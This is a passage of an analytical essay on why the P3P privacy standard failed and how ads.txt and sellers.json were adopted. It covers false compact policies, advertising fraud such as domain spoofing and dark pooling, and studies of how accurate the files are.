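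The software checked for invalid codes, missing required codes, and contradictory codes, such as a code for telephone marketing in a policy that listed no phone numbers. It found at least one of these errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. The figure would have been much higher if the researchers had counted a very common but harmless mistake, an unnecessary letter after the code CUR. But some companies ran many of the sites. Six domains accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies, and when the researchers counted each domain's policy once, the error rate fell to 24%.

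Some of the faults were clearly accidental, such as writing OPT for OTP or using a code from an early draft of the standard. Amazon's use of AMZN was deliberate, and its film database, IMDb, sent IMDB. Preliminary work in 2009 found that Facebook's entire policy was HONK. By 2010 Facebook had switched to two real codes, which indicated that it had a way of resolving disputes and that its privacy policy referred to a law, but disclosed nothing about data.

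Thousands of sites had copied their policies from advice on how to get past the filter. One source was a page on Microsoft's own support site, which recommended CAO PSA OUR to developers whose cookies Internet Explorer was blocking by mistake, for example when a page displayed another page from the same server inside a frame. The string omitted the categories of data and the retention period. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times, a quarter of all the faulty policies. Only 31 of the sites that used it had the full policy that P3P required. Microsoft removed the page shortly after the study appeared.

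Internet Explorer's default setting would have blocked 381 of the 33,139 policies, and 118 of those 381 had no detectable errors. It would have let through about 98% of the policies that did have errors.

The company TRUSTe reviewed websites' privacy practices and awarded a seal to those that passed, but its certified sites were no less likely to have errors in their compact policies. Of the 391 certified sites that sent compact policies, 34.3% had errors in them, compared with 33.7% of the whole sample. TRUSTe later acknowledged that it didn't check P3P in its reviews and had no plans to start.

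These checks covered validity and contradictions but not accuracy, so they couldn't detect a well-formed false policy. A blog post on the publisher O'Reilly's site had recommended a longer string that would get a cookie past any of the browser's privacy settings. Its codes were all valid and didn't conflict, so the software counted all 4,360 copies as free of errors. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of the sites by hand. Half had no prose privacy policy that they could find, and none of the other 15 policies properly matched the string. If the remaining copies were no better, the share of unreliable policies was closer to 47% than 34%. The real figure could be higher, since the researchers couldn't check most of the other policies. Many of the faulty policies came from people who had misread a complicated standard or copied a line of code without knowing what it meant, so these figures don't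 show that half the companies were lying.

### Whether people would have used the information

The false statements may not explain P3P's failure if true ones would not have mattered to anyone. Cranor's group had built a search engine, Privacy Finder, that read sites' full P3P policies and showed a small privacy rating beside each result. To test whether the ratings affected what people bought, the researchers invited 89 people to a laboratory to try what they described as a new shopping search engine.

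Each participant bought two items with their own credit card, one that the researchers expected to raise privacy concerns and one that they didn't. The researchers chose the stores and arranged with them to adjust their prices slightly, so that the stores with the best privacy policies were also the most expensive. They varied when and where the privacy ratings appeared. Without ratings, most people bought from the cheapest store. When ratings appeared, a significant number paid more to buy from a store with better privacy, especially for the sensitive item. The ratings had the most influence when they appeared in the search results, before people had visited any of the stores.

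The study was small, with about 22 people in each of four conditions, and shoppers at home may pay less attention. But the participants gave up actual money, which is better evidence than people saying in a survey that they care about privacy. The result suggests that a rating people can see at the right moment can change a decision.

Hardly anyone saw such a rating in practice. Internet Explorer could translate a site's full policy into English, but users had to find the option in a menu that never mentioned P3P. When the browser blocked a cookie, it showed a small icon of an eye partly covered by a no-entry sign. Cranor asked hundreds of people at her talks what the icon meant, and almost nobody knew, except in groups of privacy experts.

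Ratings would also have caused problems. Privacy Finder did not check whether P3P policies were accurate, so Wachovia's inaccurate file met even its strictest standard. An early version marked sites with a green or red bird and gave no symbol to those without P3P. People considered a site with a red bird worse than one with no policy, so a company with poor practices was better off not publishing one. The researchers replaced the birds with a row of boxes, with more of them green the closer a policy came to the user's preferences.

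### Why P3P failed

Rigo Wenning, W3C's legal counsel, blamed browser makers for P3P's failure. "We did not manage to convince the browsers, that's the big failure," he told Out-Law News (2009). Websites had published the information, he said, and the browsers did nothing with it. Netscape 7 had some support for P3P, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. W3C gave up on version 1.1 because too few companies were willing to implement it.

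The shopping experiment partly supports Wenning, since browsers that displayed ratings might well have changed what people did. But his explanation doesn't account for the poor quality of the policies. Internet Explorer did act on P3P, and its rule gave companies a reason to send AMZN. If Firefox and Safari had copied the rule, they would probably have received the same meaningless policies.

Cranor attributes P3P's failure to a lack of incentives, which fits the adoption figures well. A few companies wanted to be known as leaders on privacy, but most of the rest wanted to keep browsers from blocking their cookies, and the government pressure that led to P3P had subsided by 2002. Her account overlaps with Wenning's, because browsers were in the best position to provide the incentive.

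In 2000, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and another campaign group, Junkbusters, argued that P3P served mainly to delay legislation. McGeveran's *Programmed Privacy Promises* (2001) cites a newspaper report that Microsoft was promoting P3P to help the industry ward off new privacy laws. That motive would explain why companies neglected P3P once the threat of legislation had passed. However, P3P's designers included privacy advocates, who described it as an addition to privacy law. McGeveran also thought it could work alongside law, in a market where courts treated P3P policies as contracts. EPIC's charge is a plausible account of why some companies supported P3P, but a weaker account of how its designers meant it to work.

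Others thought the standard was too complicated. Companies disagreed for years about the vocabulary, and at one point Cranor counted about three dozen proposed types of recipient. She later found that users needed no more than three. Some distinctions confused the people who wrote the policies. Commercial sites, for example, declared that they kept data for "historical" purposes, a value meant for government archives. Critics also complained that P3P wasn't detailed enough. Amazon eventually replaced AMZN with a compact policy that appeared valid, but declined to publish a proper full one because of the format's "binary limitations".

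Complexity explains many of the honest mistakes, but not HONK. The full policies were complicated, yet most of their syntax errors did not stop software from reading them. The compact policies were much simpler, but they merged companies' statements, which harmed companies that reported their practices accurately. Leon and colleagues concluded that most errors in compact policies came from people who wanted to avoid the cookie filter and gave no thought to accuracy.

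TRUSTe's president, Fran Maier, responded to the 2010 study by blaming barriers to implementation and "disregard by consumers". Consumers didn't use P3P, but most had never heard of it, and many in the shopping experiment acted on the information once they saw it. TRUSTe also had a reason to play down P3P's importance, because a third of its certified sites with compact policies had got them wrong.

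Cranor's account of incentives and the details of Internet Explorer's rule together explain most of what happened. The rule rewarded companies for sending a compact policy and punished some of them for sending an accurate one. Since the browser never checked the contents, the easiest way to get the reward was to make up a policy or copy one from a blog. Leon and colleagues expected errors to decline over time if the browser rejected invalid policies, but they warned that companies might start making errors that were harder for software to detect. A validity check would have stopped AMZN and Microsoft's own recommendation, but all 4,360 copies of the O'Reilly string would have passed, which suggests the warning was right. Catching those copies would have required a separate record of what each company did with its cookies, and no such record existed.

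### Lawsuits without regulators

Regulators could have investigated misleading P3P policies, but as of June 2012 Cranor knew of no public enforcement action anywhere based on P3P. At a W3C workshop in November 2002, panellists from the European Commission, the Ontario privacy commissioner's office and the New York attorney general's office agreed that a P3P policy was as binding on a company as a policy in prose. The FTC had already taken action against companies whose prose policies were deceptive, and Leon and colleagues thought its powers also covered machine-readable policies.

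Private lawsuits came first. In March 2011 a group of users sued Amazon, alleging among other things that its compact policy had bypassed their browser settings. A judge dismissed the case in December, largely because the users hadn't alleged that Amazon had harmed them. They revised the complaint, and in June 2012 the judge let one claim proceed. Other users sued Facebook and Google in early 2012 over similar policies.

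By then Facebook had stopped pretending to have a P3P policy. In place of the codes, its servers sent an English sentence saying it had none, with a link to an explanation. Google did much the same. These statements were more honest than HONK, but Internet Explorer couldn't interpret them and continued to accept the cookies.

No regulator penalised a false P3P policy, so there is no evidence from P3P on whether penalties would have made policies more accurate. Global Privacy Control, which is backed by California law, provides better evidence on that question. W3C retired the P3P 1.1 specification in August 2018.

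## ads.txt: how buyers' refusal to pay produced adoption

An ads.txt file publicly lists the companies that may sell a website's advertising space. IAB Tech Lab, a trade body that writes technical standards for online advertising, released the format in May 2017. Software that buys advertising can look for a seller in the file and refuse to pay one that isn't listed. The check succeeds only if the software finds an exact match, whereas Internet Explorer accepted cookies that came with a meaningless P3P policy.

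### Selling space under another site's name

When someone opens a news page, an automated auction often decides which advertisement appears. The website, or publisher, offers the space through an exchange, a company that runs these auctions. The exchange sends a description of the space, called a bid request, to buying tools that bid for advertisers. The winner's advertisement then loads on the page. The whole process takes milliseconds and happens billions of times a day. Sometimes the winner is another exchange, which resells the space in a second auction.

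A bid request names the website, but before ads.txt buyers had no reliable way to confirm the name. In a fraud called domain spoofing, someone could open an account with an exchange, build a nearly empty page, use software to imitate a person reading it, and offer its ad space as nytimes.com. The advertiser paid to reach New York Times readers but reached none of them.

In late 2017, 16 publishers compared their own sales records with what buying tools were offering in their names. According to Digiday's *Study*, they found that advertisers were spending $3.5 million a day on fake video space. In the worst case, only one in 400 video slots offered under a publisher's name was real. The total is hard to check because the consultant who ran the study gave no figures for individual companies. The publishers also wanted to promote ads.txt.

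### One line of a file and how buyers check it

This line comes from CNN's file in May 2019:

```
google.com, pub-7439281311086140, DIRECT, f08c47fec0942fa0
```

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | google.com | A company that may sell CNN's space |
| Account | pub-7439281311086140 | The account at that exchange that may offer the space |
| Relationship | DIRECT | CNN controls the account; RESELLER would mean that another company controls it with CNN's permission |
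| Certification ID (optional) | f08c47fec0942fa0 | Google's number with the Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry certification body |

Every site puts the file at the same address, in this case cnn.com/ads.txt, so buyers can collect the lists in advance. Suppose a buying tool then receives a bid request with these details:

```
site:      cnn.com
exchange:  google.com
account:   pub-7439281311086140
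```

The tool looks in CNN's file for a line with the same exchange and account. It finds one, so it can bid. If a fraudster offers "CNN" space from a different account at Google, the exchange matches but the account doesn't, and the tool doesn't bid. The fraudster can't add the account to the list without controlling CNN's website. Using CNN's account number wouldn't help either, because an honest exchange would send the money to CNN. If the space has passed through several companies, the buyer can repeat the check for each of them. Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers*, the current guide to its buying tool, describes checking every seller in the chain.

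Mistakes in the file usually hurt the publisher. If CNN misspells the name of an exchange, buyers may pass over CNN's real advertising space, so CNN has a reason to fix the error. CNN also has less reason to lie than many of the companies that published P3P policies, because publishers are victims of the fraud that ads.txt is meant to prevent, and the file lists who may sell their space.

If a site has no file, there is nothing to check, and the buyer has to decide whether to take the risk.

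### The slow start

Few publishers adopted the format at first. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent researcher, began crawling the 100,000 most popular websites weekly in August 2017 and found 101 files in the first week, as he reports in *Enhancing user transparency in online ads ecosystem with site self-disclosures*. In September, Ben Kneen, who publishes the trade site Ad Ops Insider, checked the 10,000 most popular sites. He excluded pornography and the sites of Google, Amazon and Facebook, which don't sell their ad space through other companies. Of the remaining sites, 1,930 sold advertising, and 248 of those (12.8%) had a file, according to his *State of Ads.txt Adoption* (2017).

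Publishers said an ads.txt file took only a few hours to create, so the effort required doesn't explain the delay very well. Digiday's *Ads.txt, created to help publishers fight fraud, isn’t being adopted by publishers* reports that web developers had other work and that many people at publishing companies didn't understand the benefit. Some publishers also made money through resellers they had never authorised and didn't want buyers to know.

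Publishers and buyers were also waiting for each other. The buying firm DataXu could already detect which sites had ads.txt files, but it hadn't limited its purchases to those sites because they didn't offer enough ad space to fill its campaigns. Publishers felt little pressure to post a file while buyers still paid for space on sites without one.

### Google's announcement

On 21 September 2017, Google announced that its buying tool, DoubleClick Bid Manager, would start enforcing ads.txt files by the end of October. If a site had a file, the tool would buy that site's ad space only from sellers listed in it (Shodjai, 2017, *Working with the industry towards a fraud-free media supply chain*). Three weeks later, Kapoor (2017) wrote in *Improving protections for publishers* that Google's exchange and its AdSense advertising network would also filter out unlisted sellers by the end of the year.

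Kneen's figure for adoption took four months to reach 12.8%, then rose to 44% in about six weeks, by 1 November. Google's platforms began filtering a week later, on 8 November, according to *Preventing unauthorized inventory* (Bjorke, 2017). The increase therefore came before Google's filter had blocked any sales, so if Google caused the increase, it did so by announcing the filter.

Several people who worked with publishers thought Google deserved most of the credit. One, who ran Advelvet, a firm that helps publishers set minimum prices in Google's exchange, told Digiday in *‘It can be good to have a big stick’* that only 20% of the publishers working with his firm had ads.txt files before Google announced its plans. By early November, he said, all those working directly with the firm had them. Google owned the most popular exchange, the most popular buying tool and the most popular software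 for managing a site's advertising. In mid-October it emailed publishers on its exchange, telling them to update their files "in order to prevent impact to your earnings". Kneen considered Google's announcement the main cause, partly because it led the other big exchanges to press their own clients.

The difficulty with this explanation is that Google's rule let publishers without a file keep selling through Google exactly as before. A publisher that posted a file could lose sales, because Google would block any reseller missing from it. The file also protected the publisher from counterfeiters, but that benefit had persuaded few publishers to post one over the summer.

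Some publishers may have thought the rule was stricter than it was. On 6 October, the advertising technology firm Admixer told publishers in a post called *Google makes Ads.txt mandatory in October 2017* that Google would stop buying that month from sites without a file. Google's written announcements contained no such rule. Other publishers may have expected one soon, and a Google executive told Digiday that the company had discussed requiring files but had set no date.

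Liane Nadeau, who ran automated buying at the advertising agency DigitasLBi, had already made the harsher threat. In *An open letter to publishers on ads.txt*, she told them that buyers were prepared to stop buying from sites without files as early as the fourth quarter of 2017. She compared spoofed space to fake designer handbags and ads.txt to a list of authorised shops. The letter seems to have appeared shortly before Google's announcement, since Kneen's first count already mentions it. Other technology firms were building tools for the format at the time, and the online magazine Slate posted its file a few weeks before Google said its buying tool would enforce the standard.

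The timing of adoption isn't enough to separate Google's effect from the other causes, because there was no comparable group of publishers that Google's decision didn't affect. Google probably mattered most, given its size and how quickly publishers adopted ads.txt. But most of the other explanations also involve buyers threatening to withhold money, so the evidence that pressure from buyers led to adoption is stronger than the evidence for how much of that pressure came from Google.

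The adoption of ads.txt supports Cranor's view that companies publish when someone rewards them for it. It is also evidence against the hope that a simple, useful format will spread before buyers refuse to pay companies that don't use it, although four months is a short time for a new standard to spread.

### Refusing sites without a file

Google moved to the stricter rule much later, in July 2018, when it gave advertisers the option of buying only from sites with ads.txt files. AdExchanger's *Google Strengthens Ads.txt Enforcement* reported a month later that advertisers using this option accounted for 15% of purchases on the platform. The advertising space available to them was scarcer and more expensive, partly because the cheap counterfeits were gone. According to Cross's *Google Sets Ads.txt Only as Default on Display & Video 360* (2019), Google planned to make the option its default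 by the end of 2018, then postponed the change to August 2019.

| What the buying tool finds | Google's rule from November 2017 | Google's default from August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A file that lists the seller as DIRECT | Can bid | Can bid |
| A file that omits the seller | Refuses | Refuses |
| No file | Can bid | Refuses, unless the advertiser changes the setting |

Nearly 90% of the publishers Google worked with had ads.txt files by July 2018, before the stricter default, according to *New ads.txt-only inventory control in Display & Video 360* (Maurer, 2018). Google's crawler had found about 11,000 files on 12 October 2017 and more than 100,000 by 30 November, though it may also have searched more sites by then. Olejnik counted 14,741 files in March 2018 and 18,062 that December, checking the same number of popular sites each time. Growth was therefore much faster in the first months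 after Google's announcement than later in 2018.

Industry certification added some pressure. Digiday's *The state of ads.txt* reported that in early 2018 the Trustworthy Accountability Group made having an ads.txt file a condition of its certificate for publishers. By then, 57% of the top 1,000 sites selling advertising through automated systems had a file, up from 16% the previous September.

### Who adopted it, and whether buyers obeyed it

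For *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (2019), the most careful study of the standard, Bashir, Arshad and colleagues crawled the 100,000 most popular websites 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019, adding newly popular sites from October 2018. At the end, about 20% of the top 100,000 had an ads.txt file. Most of the 100,000 sites had no use for one, because they carried no advertising or didn't sell it through exchanges. Among sites where the researchers saw advertisements from auctions, adoption was 62%, up from 47% a year earlier.

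Adoption was also concentrated among the companies with the most to lose, as it was with P3P. Popular sites, whose names are worth more to a fraudster, were more likely to have a file. About 40% of the top thousand had one, compared with about 10% of the bottom thousand. Among sites in the top thousand that sold ads through auctions, the figure was 87%.

A more recent count suggests that the format has lasted. Wakefield (2025), in *Adoption of Supply Chain Transparency Standards in Europe*, reports that at least 72.64% of 2,054 European online news publishers had an ads.txt file. All of them carried advertising, but the researchers didn't check whether they sold it through automated systems, so some didn't need a file. The researchers may also have missed some files because of technical problems. The true rate among publishers that need a file is therefore probably higher. But news sites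 have long been among the most frequent users of ads.txt, so the figure is weak evidence about other kinds of website.

Bashir and colleagues also tested whether buyers respected the files. An automated browser opened each site's home page and a series of links from it, recording the chain of calls between companies' servers before each advertisement appeared. From 135 million of these chains, the researchers worked out who had sold the space to whom, then checked whether the site's file listed each seller.

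Most of the advertisements came through authorised sellers. In April 2018, 46% of the sites with ads.txt files had no violations in the sample, and a year later the figure was 77%. Violations tended to happen further down the supply chain, after the ad space had been sold at least once. This is consistent with the big exchanges enforcing the standard in their own auctions and smaller companies being less careful.

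But some of the big exchanges bought from sellers that weren't authorised. OpenX, for example, bought space from JustPremium on 138 sites, none of which listed JustPremium in its ads.txt file. AppNexus bought from GumGum, another unlisted seller, on 225 sites. Both OpenX and AppNexus had publicly announced that they would enforce ads.txt. Bashir and colleagues couldn't tell why the exchanges made these purchases. The exchanges may have been placing advertisements themselves instead of reselling the space, since many exchanges also buy for advertisers.

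Only 59% of the sites in the study that sold space through Google's exchange had an ads.txt file, so buyers couldn't use ads.txt to check sellers on the other 41%. Google's own figure the year before was nearly 90%. The difference is probably because Google counted publishers it worked with, while the researchers counted every site where they saw Google's auctions.

Bashir and colleagues say their study measures compliance with the files, not fraud. Their browser visited the real websites, while a spoofed advertisement loads on a fake page elsewhere. They also compared company names but not account numbers, so a sale through the right exchange but the wrong account would have counted as compliant. To study fraud directly, they would have needed an exchange's private data or their own website that sold advertising. They tried to set up such a site, but every exchange they contacted wanted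 one with millions of visitors a month.

### What happened to the fraud

One small test compared purchases with and without enforcement. The Guardian's American edition and the advertising technology firm MightyHive bought video advertising that was supposed to appear on the Guardian's site, and found that sellers of fake space had intercepted 72% of the money. According to AdExchanger, unauthorised sellers in the test offered Guardian space on the open market, but not through buying tools that bought only authorised space, as would be expected if the check works. However, the test covered only one publisher, and both MightyHive and Google, which also took part, earned money from the buying tools that did well in it.

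Evidence on a much larger scale comes from 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), a fraud operation that ran partly on ordinary people's infected computers. It counterfeited more than 10,000 websites and, at its peak, sent at least 3 billion bid requests a day, though not all of them led to a sale. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (2018), alleged that one of 3ve's schemes had cost businesses more than $29 million.

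While investigating 3ve, Google and the security firm White Ops compared its bid requests from early 2018 with the ads.txt files of the sites it was imitating. They report in *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) that 80.3% of the requests came from sellers not listed in the relevant file, and conclude that ads.txt would have blocked over 80% of 3ve's advertising space if every company in the industry had enforced it.

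That is an estimate of what full enforcement could have done, not of the money ads.txt saved. Google's own tools had already been refusing unlisted sellers for months, so some of these requests would have failed anyway. Google had also helped create ads.txt, and White Ops sold protection against advertising fraud. Both companies had access to traffic that independent researchers didn't, but nobody outside the investigation seems to have checked the figure. The remaining 20% or so came through sellers listed in the files, so an ads.txt check alone would have let those requests through.

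The fraudsters changed tactics as publishers adopted the standard. White Ops' chief technology officer told AdExchanger, in *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators*, that 3ve had to imitate smaller and less recognisable websites. It also moved to sites without ads.txt files, and there was some evidence that it moved into mobile apps, which ads.txt didn't cover at the time. IAB Tech Lab released a version for apps in March 2019.

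These changes probably made 3ve less profitable, since an obscure website's name is worth less than a famous one's. But AdExchanger's headline overstates the effect of ads.txt. The operation was still running in autumn 2018, a year after publishers began adopting the files in large numbers. It stopped when the FBI and technology companies cut off its servers and domains, and its bid requests fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

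## ads.txt: how accurate the files are when they can be cross-checked

About a fifth of 3ve's fake bid requests came through sellers that the imitated sites had listed, so finding a seller in an ads.txt file doesn't prove that a sale is honest. Buyers can also check the file against sellers.json, a format IAB Tech Lab introduced in 2019, in which each exchange lists the accounts it pays. An exchange has its own reasons to know whom it pays, and it keeps its list separately from the publisher. Researchers who compared the two files found that nearly all lines in ads.txt files follow the format, but that many are wrong, out of date or impossible to confirm.

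### Checking one line against the exchange's list

In early 2023 the question-and-answer site Quora had this line in its ads.txt file:

```
google.com, pub-9435010515680227, DIRECT, f08c47fec0942fa0
```

Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, print it beside the matching entry from Google's sellers.json:

```
seller_id:    pub-9435010515680227
seller_type:  PUBLISHER
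name:         Quora Inc
domain:       quora.com
```

A buyer reads google.com in Quora's line, searches Google's list for the account number and compares the two descriptions. Quora wrote DIRECT, meaning that it controls the account. Google wrote PUBLISHER, meaning that it pays the owner of the site, and gave quora.com as the owner's domain, so the two descriptions agree.

An exchange can also label an account INTERMEDIARY or BOTH. An INTERMEDIARY sells space on other companies' sites, and its account should appear as RESELLER in ads.txt. Google bases the label on how the seller is paid, according to its page *Identifying sellers through Sellers.json*.

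The same comparison can expose a false line. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found 42,412 websites, including WikiHow and IGN, that listed account 100141 at the ad network Conversant as DIRECT. One publisher is very unlikely to run them all. Conversant states that the account belongs to 33Across, another advertising firm, and that 33Across is an intermediary, so the sites should have listed the account as RESELLER.

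Looking up an ads.txt account number in the exchange's list does not always identify the account's owner. The exchange may not publish a list, or the number may be missing from it because somebody mistyped it, made it up or left it in the ads.txt file after the account closed. Exchanges can also mark an entry as confidential, which hides the owner's name and domain but not the account number or type. In March 2023, Google did this for 75.5% of its roughly 1.28 million entries. Google says some publishers hold accounts in their personal names and may want privacy, and it advises buyers not to base purchases on whether an entry is confidential. Buyers who follow that advice will often buy without knowing who owns the account.

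### Valid lines with the wrong contents

The clearest measurement of validity comes from Wakefield's 2025 study of European news publishers, which found that 99.83% of the lines in 1,492 ads.txt files were valid. One invalid line had "RIVENDITORE", Italian for reseller, where the format accepts only the English word.

The researchers then collected the name of every exchange in the valid lines and tried to download its sellers.json file. About 61% of the attempts succeeded. Most of the failures came from errors in ads.txt, such as "ubiconproject.com" for rubiconproject.com, or an account number where the exchange's name should be. Some exchanges had also made mistakes. Based on an automated check, an estimated 47 sellers.json files wouldn't load because of errors such as a missing bracket.

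About 79% of the valid lines matched an entry in an exchange's list. This is higher than the 61%, probably because most lines name a few large exchanges and spell them correctly, whereas each misspelling adds a failed download even if it appears in only one file.

The 99.83% measures only whether lines follow the format, though the trade site PPC Land reported it as a "high accuracy rate". The 79% doesn't measure accuracy either. Wakefield matched lines by account number, so the 42,412 sites that wrongly called 33Across's account DIRECT would all have counted as matches. Some of the unmatched lines may have been true but named an exchange whose list wouldn't load.

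Bashir and colleagues had found a similar problem in their 2018 and 2019 crawls. The correctly formatted lines listed 2,381 different seller domains, of which only 1,035 existed. Other lines listed a real but incorrect domain. For example, some publishers wrote doubleclick.net, where Google holds its auctions, instead of google.com, the name Google requires in ads.txt. The researchers estimated that errors of this kind accounted for about 20% of the distinct sellers in their data.

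These counts make the files look worse than they were for buyers, because they give a single typo the same weight as a name that appears on thousands of sites. Such mistakes mainly hurt the publishers that make them. False lines that help someone sell advertising are a more serious problem.

### Unrelated sites that share an account

A false line can pass both the format check and a comparison with sellers.json. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, illustrate this with an imaginary publisher, sportsnews.example. An exchange called adx reviews the publisher and gives it an account. The publisher also owns nbanews.example and uses the same account there, which is normal. The publisher then lets an unrelated, low-quality site, fakesportsnews.example, use the account in return for a share of the revenue. The exchange would have rejected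 that site if the site had applied for its own account.

| Site selling the space | Line in its ads.txt file | Owner in the exchange's list | Real relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| sportsnews.example | adx, sellerid, DIRECT | sportsnews.example | The owner's own site |
| nbanews.example | adx, sellerid, DIRECT | sportsnews.example | A subsidiary |
| fakesportsnews.example | adx, sellerid, DIRECT | sportsnews.example | An unrelated site that pays for access |

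When fakesportsnews.example offers an ad slot, the buyer finds the account in both the site's file and the exchange's list, where it is registered to a publisher that the exchange has reviewed. The only warning is that the owner's domain differs from the site's. A buyer who rejected the slot for that reason would also have to reject nbanews.example, because no public record states which sites may use the account.

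Advertisers call this arrangement dark pooling. The exchange still pays only the account's owner, who passes some of the money on. An intermediary can also put unrelated clients into one account, so the respectable site may not know who else is using it.

To find out how common shared accounts were, Vekaria and colleagues collected 669 websites that earlier researchers and fact-checkers had identified as sources of misinformation. In February 2022 they compared those sites' ads.txt files with those of about 20,000 popular sites. They found nearly 80,000 exchange accounts that at least two sites listed. About 8,700 of these shared accounts appeared in the file of at least one misinformation site.

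Many of the 80,000 were legitimate, since sister sites may share an account and resellers are supposed to represent many publishers. The researchers identified more than one owner in 85% of the pools that contained a misinformation site, compared with 41% of the others. Pool size may explain part of that gap. Pools with a misinformation site averaged 412 websites and the others about 20, and a bigger pool is more likely to contain both a misinformation site and a second owner.

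The files also can't prove that money changed hands, since anyone can copy a line from another publisher's file. So the researchers loaded each misinformation site twice in an automated browser and searched the advertising traffic for any account number in the ads.txt and sellers.json files they had collected. They confirmed that 297 pools were in use across 38 exchanges, including 79 that the comparison of files had missed. Of the 297 pools, at least 203 included unrelated owners, 15 had a single owner, and the ownership of the rest was unclear. Google had issued the account numbers for 120 of the pools. Browser traffic usually includes only the winning bids, so the true number of pools in use was probably higher.

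In ten further rounds of visits, the researchers clicked on the advertisements to see who had paid for them. They found 55 brands that they classed as reputable because their websites were among the thousand most popular, including Nike, Microsoft and Harvard. More than half of the misinformation sites in dark pools carried advertisements from such brands, compared with less than a third of the rest. Pooling may not have caused the difference, because busier sites may both join more pools and attract more advertisers. The brands don't seem to have chosen these sites. The researchers wrote to all 55, and eight of the eleven that replied said they hadn't known they were advertising there and hadn't intended to. Four had been using a service that was supposed to prevent it.

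Papadogiannakis and colleagues searched much more of the web, visiting about 7 million domains in early 2023 and finding 456,971 ads.txt files. They counted only accounts that sites had listed as DIRECT, to exclude resellers that legitimately serve many publishers, and still found 185,535 accounts shared between sites. Domain registration records often conceal the owner, so the researchers could identify the organisation behind only 3,981 sites. Even so, almost 15,000 of the shared accounts were listed by sites with at least two different owners.

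They treat the 15,000 as a minimum, which is reasonable given how few owners they could identify. It may include some false alarms, because they compared owners by name and a media group can register its sites under several companies. As a remedy, they propose that exchanges publish the full set of sites that may use each DIRECT account. A buyer could then accept nbanews.example and reject fakesportsnews.example, if the exchange had checked the set.

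### How often "DIRECT" is false

Vekaria and colleagues compared 251 misinformation sites with 251 other sites of similar popularity. They found that 64% of the misinformation sites and 51% of the others had labeled an account DIRECT that the exchange listed as an intermediary's. They also found that 83% of the misinformation sites and 65% of the others had cited an account number that the exchange didn't list at all. False entries were therefore more common on the misinformation sites, which have more to hide, but most of the other sites had them too, despite having no obvious reason to deceive anyone.

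These are percentages of sites, and an ads.txt file can have hundreds of lines, so they don't show how likely any one line is to be false. The most recent figures for individual lines come from *The Accountability Gap*, an unsigned audit from March 2026. It compares about 1.76 million DIRECT entries on 21,397 publishers' sites with the lists of 84 exchanges.

| Result of the comparison | Share of DIRECT entries |
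|---|---|
| The exchange lists the account as an intermediary's | 29% |
| The account number isn't in the exchange's list | 26% |
| The exchange lists the account as PUBLISHER or BOTH, or has no list to check | 45% |

The 29% is the most useful of the three figures because it covers cases where the exchange contradicted the publisher. Almost all of these entries (96.6%) used account numbers shared by at least six publishers, so it is unlikely that publishers were just using "direct" loosely to mean that they dealt with the exchange themselves.

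The 26% is harder to interpret. The audit suggests that Google's confidentiality setting may hide some of the missing accounts, but a confidential entry still shows the account number. Google's list may instead be incomplete, since its help page describes giving priority to certain groups of sellers. The 45% also includes some unconfirmed entries. The audit is anonymous and so deserves less trust than the academic studies, but it publishes its individual results so that others can repeat the lookups, and its findings point in the same direction as theirs.

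A false line does no harm if nobody sells through it, so the share of actual sales affected could be much lower. Pixalate reports that unauthorised direct sellers made up 4% of web traffic in the second quarter of 2025. The company sells advertising fraud detection, so it has a commercial interest in making fraud look common. But its figure covers only bid requests with a complete record of the companies involved in the sale, and sellers with something to hide may leave that record incomplete. In the 2022 study, less than a quarter of bid requests had the record at all. Pixalate's 4% and the audit's 29% measure different things, and the share of spending that goes through false DIRECT entries remains unknown.

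The exchanges' lists aren't always right either. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found people who had registered facebook.com as their own site with the ad network AdYouLike, and more than 25 entries for youtube.com in the list of another network, Reklamstore. They also identified 33 advertising intermediaries that at least one other network had listed as a PUBLISHER. If such a firm tells its clients to write DIRECT, the two records will agree, but both will be false. A comparison with sellers.json therefore misses some false entries. It also flags some entries that are merely out of date.

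### Who gains from false entries

Some advertisers prefer to buy directly from publishers because they expect fewer middlemen and less fraud. Google's buying tool has a setting that restricts purchases to sellers listed as DIRECT. An intermediary that gets its publisher clients to list it as DIRECT can reach those advertisers, and its share of the price becomes harder to see.

Publishers often copy the lines that advertising firms send them into their ads.txt files. They have good reason to add a missing seller, because buyers may refuse to buy ad space from an unlisted one, but an unnecessary or mislabelled line usually does them no harm. Filtering by buyers, which persuaded publishers to adopt ads.txt, therefore does much more to prevent omissions than false additions. As a result, a file can keep growing without anybody intending to deceive buyers.

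Shaul, who helps run the advertising firm Primis, argues in *For Transparency Into Resellers, Ads.txt Needs To Be More Like Sellers.json* that the format causes many of the errors because publishers find the files difficult to maintain. This difficulty probably explains many outdated lines and some mislabelled resellers. It is a less convincing explanation when an intermediary's account number appears as DIRECT on tens of thousands of sites, since the intermediary could send its clients a corrected line.

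Some sites copy lines from other sites' ads.txt files to look respectable. DoubleVerify's *Ads.txt Under Attack* (2025) describes a network of more than 200 sites filled with AI-generated articles. One of them, nbcsportz.com, had copied part of CNN's file. The copied account numbers wouldn't bring in money by themselves, but they could make the site appear approved by major exchanges. DoubleVerify sells protection against this kind of fraud, so its warnings about the scale of the problem need independent support. The copying itself is easier to verify, because the lines were public and DoubleVerify printed the files side by side.

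Exchanges are in the best position to correct false entries, because they issue the account numbers and know whom they pay. But they also take a share of each sale, so removing a questionable seller reduces their income. Some have also handed part of the checking to others. Google, for instance, lets approved partner firms manage many publishers' advertising through a single account. Vekaria and colleagues linked 15 of the pools they had seen in use to this programme. They also linked 27 misinformation sites to its partners, although Google prohibits advertising on sites that make unreliable claims. They couldn't tell from Google's public documents whether Google or the partners were responsible for reviewing the sites.

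Advertisers lose the most from these errors and could refuse to buy through contradicted entries. But they often don't know where their ads appeared, and a strict rule would also exclude honest publishers with outdated files. Anyone can find thousands of contradictions by comparing the public files, but the companies best able to act on them have a financial reason not to.

### Telling companies about the errors

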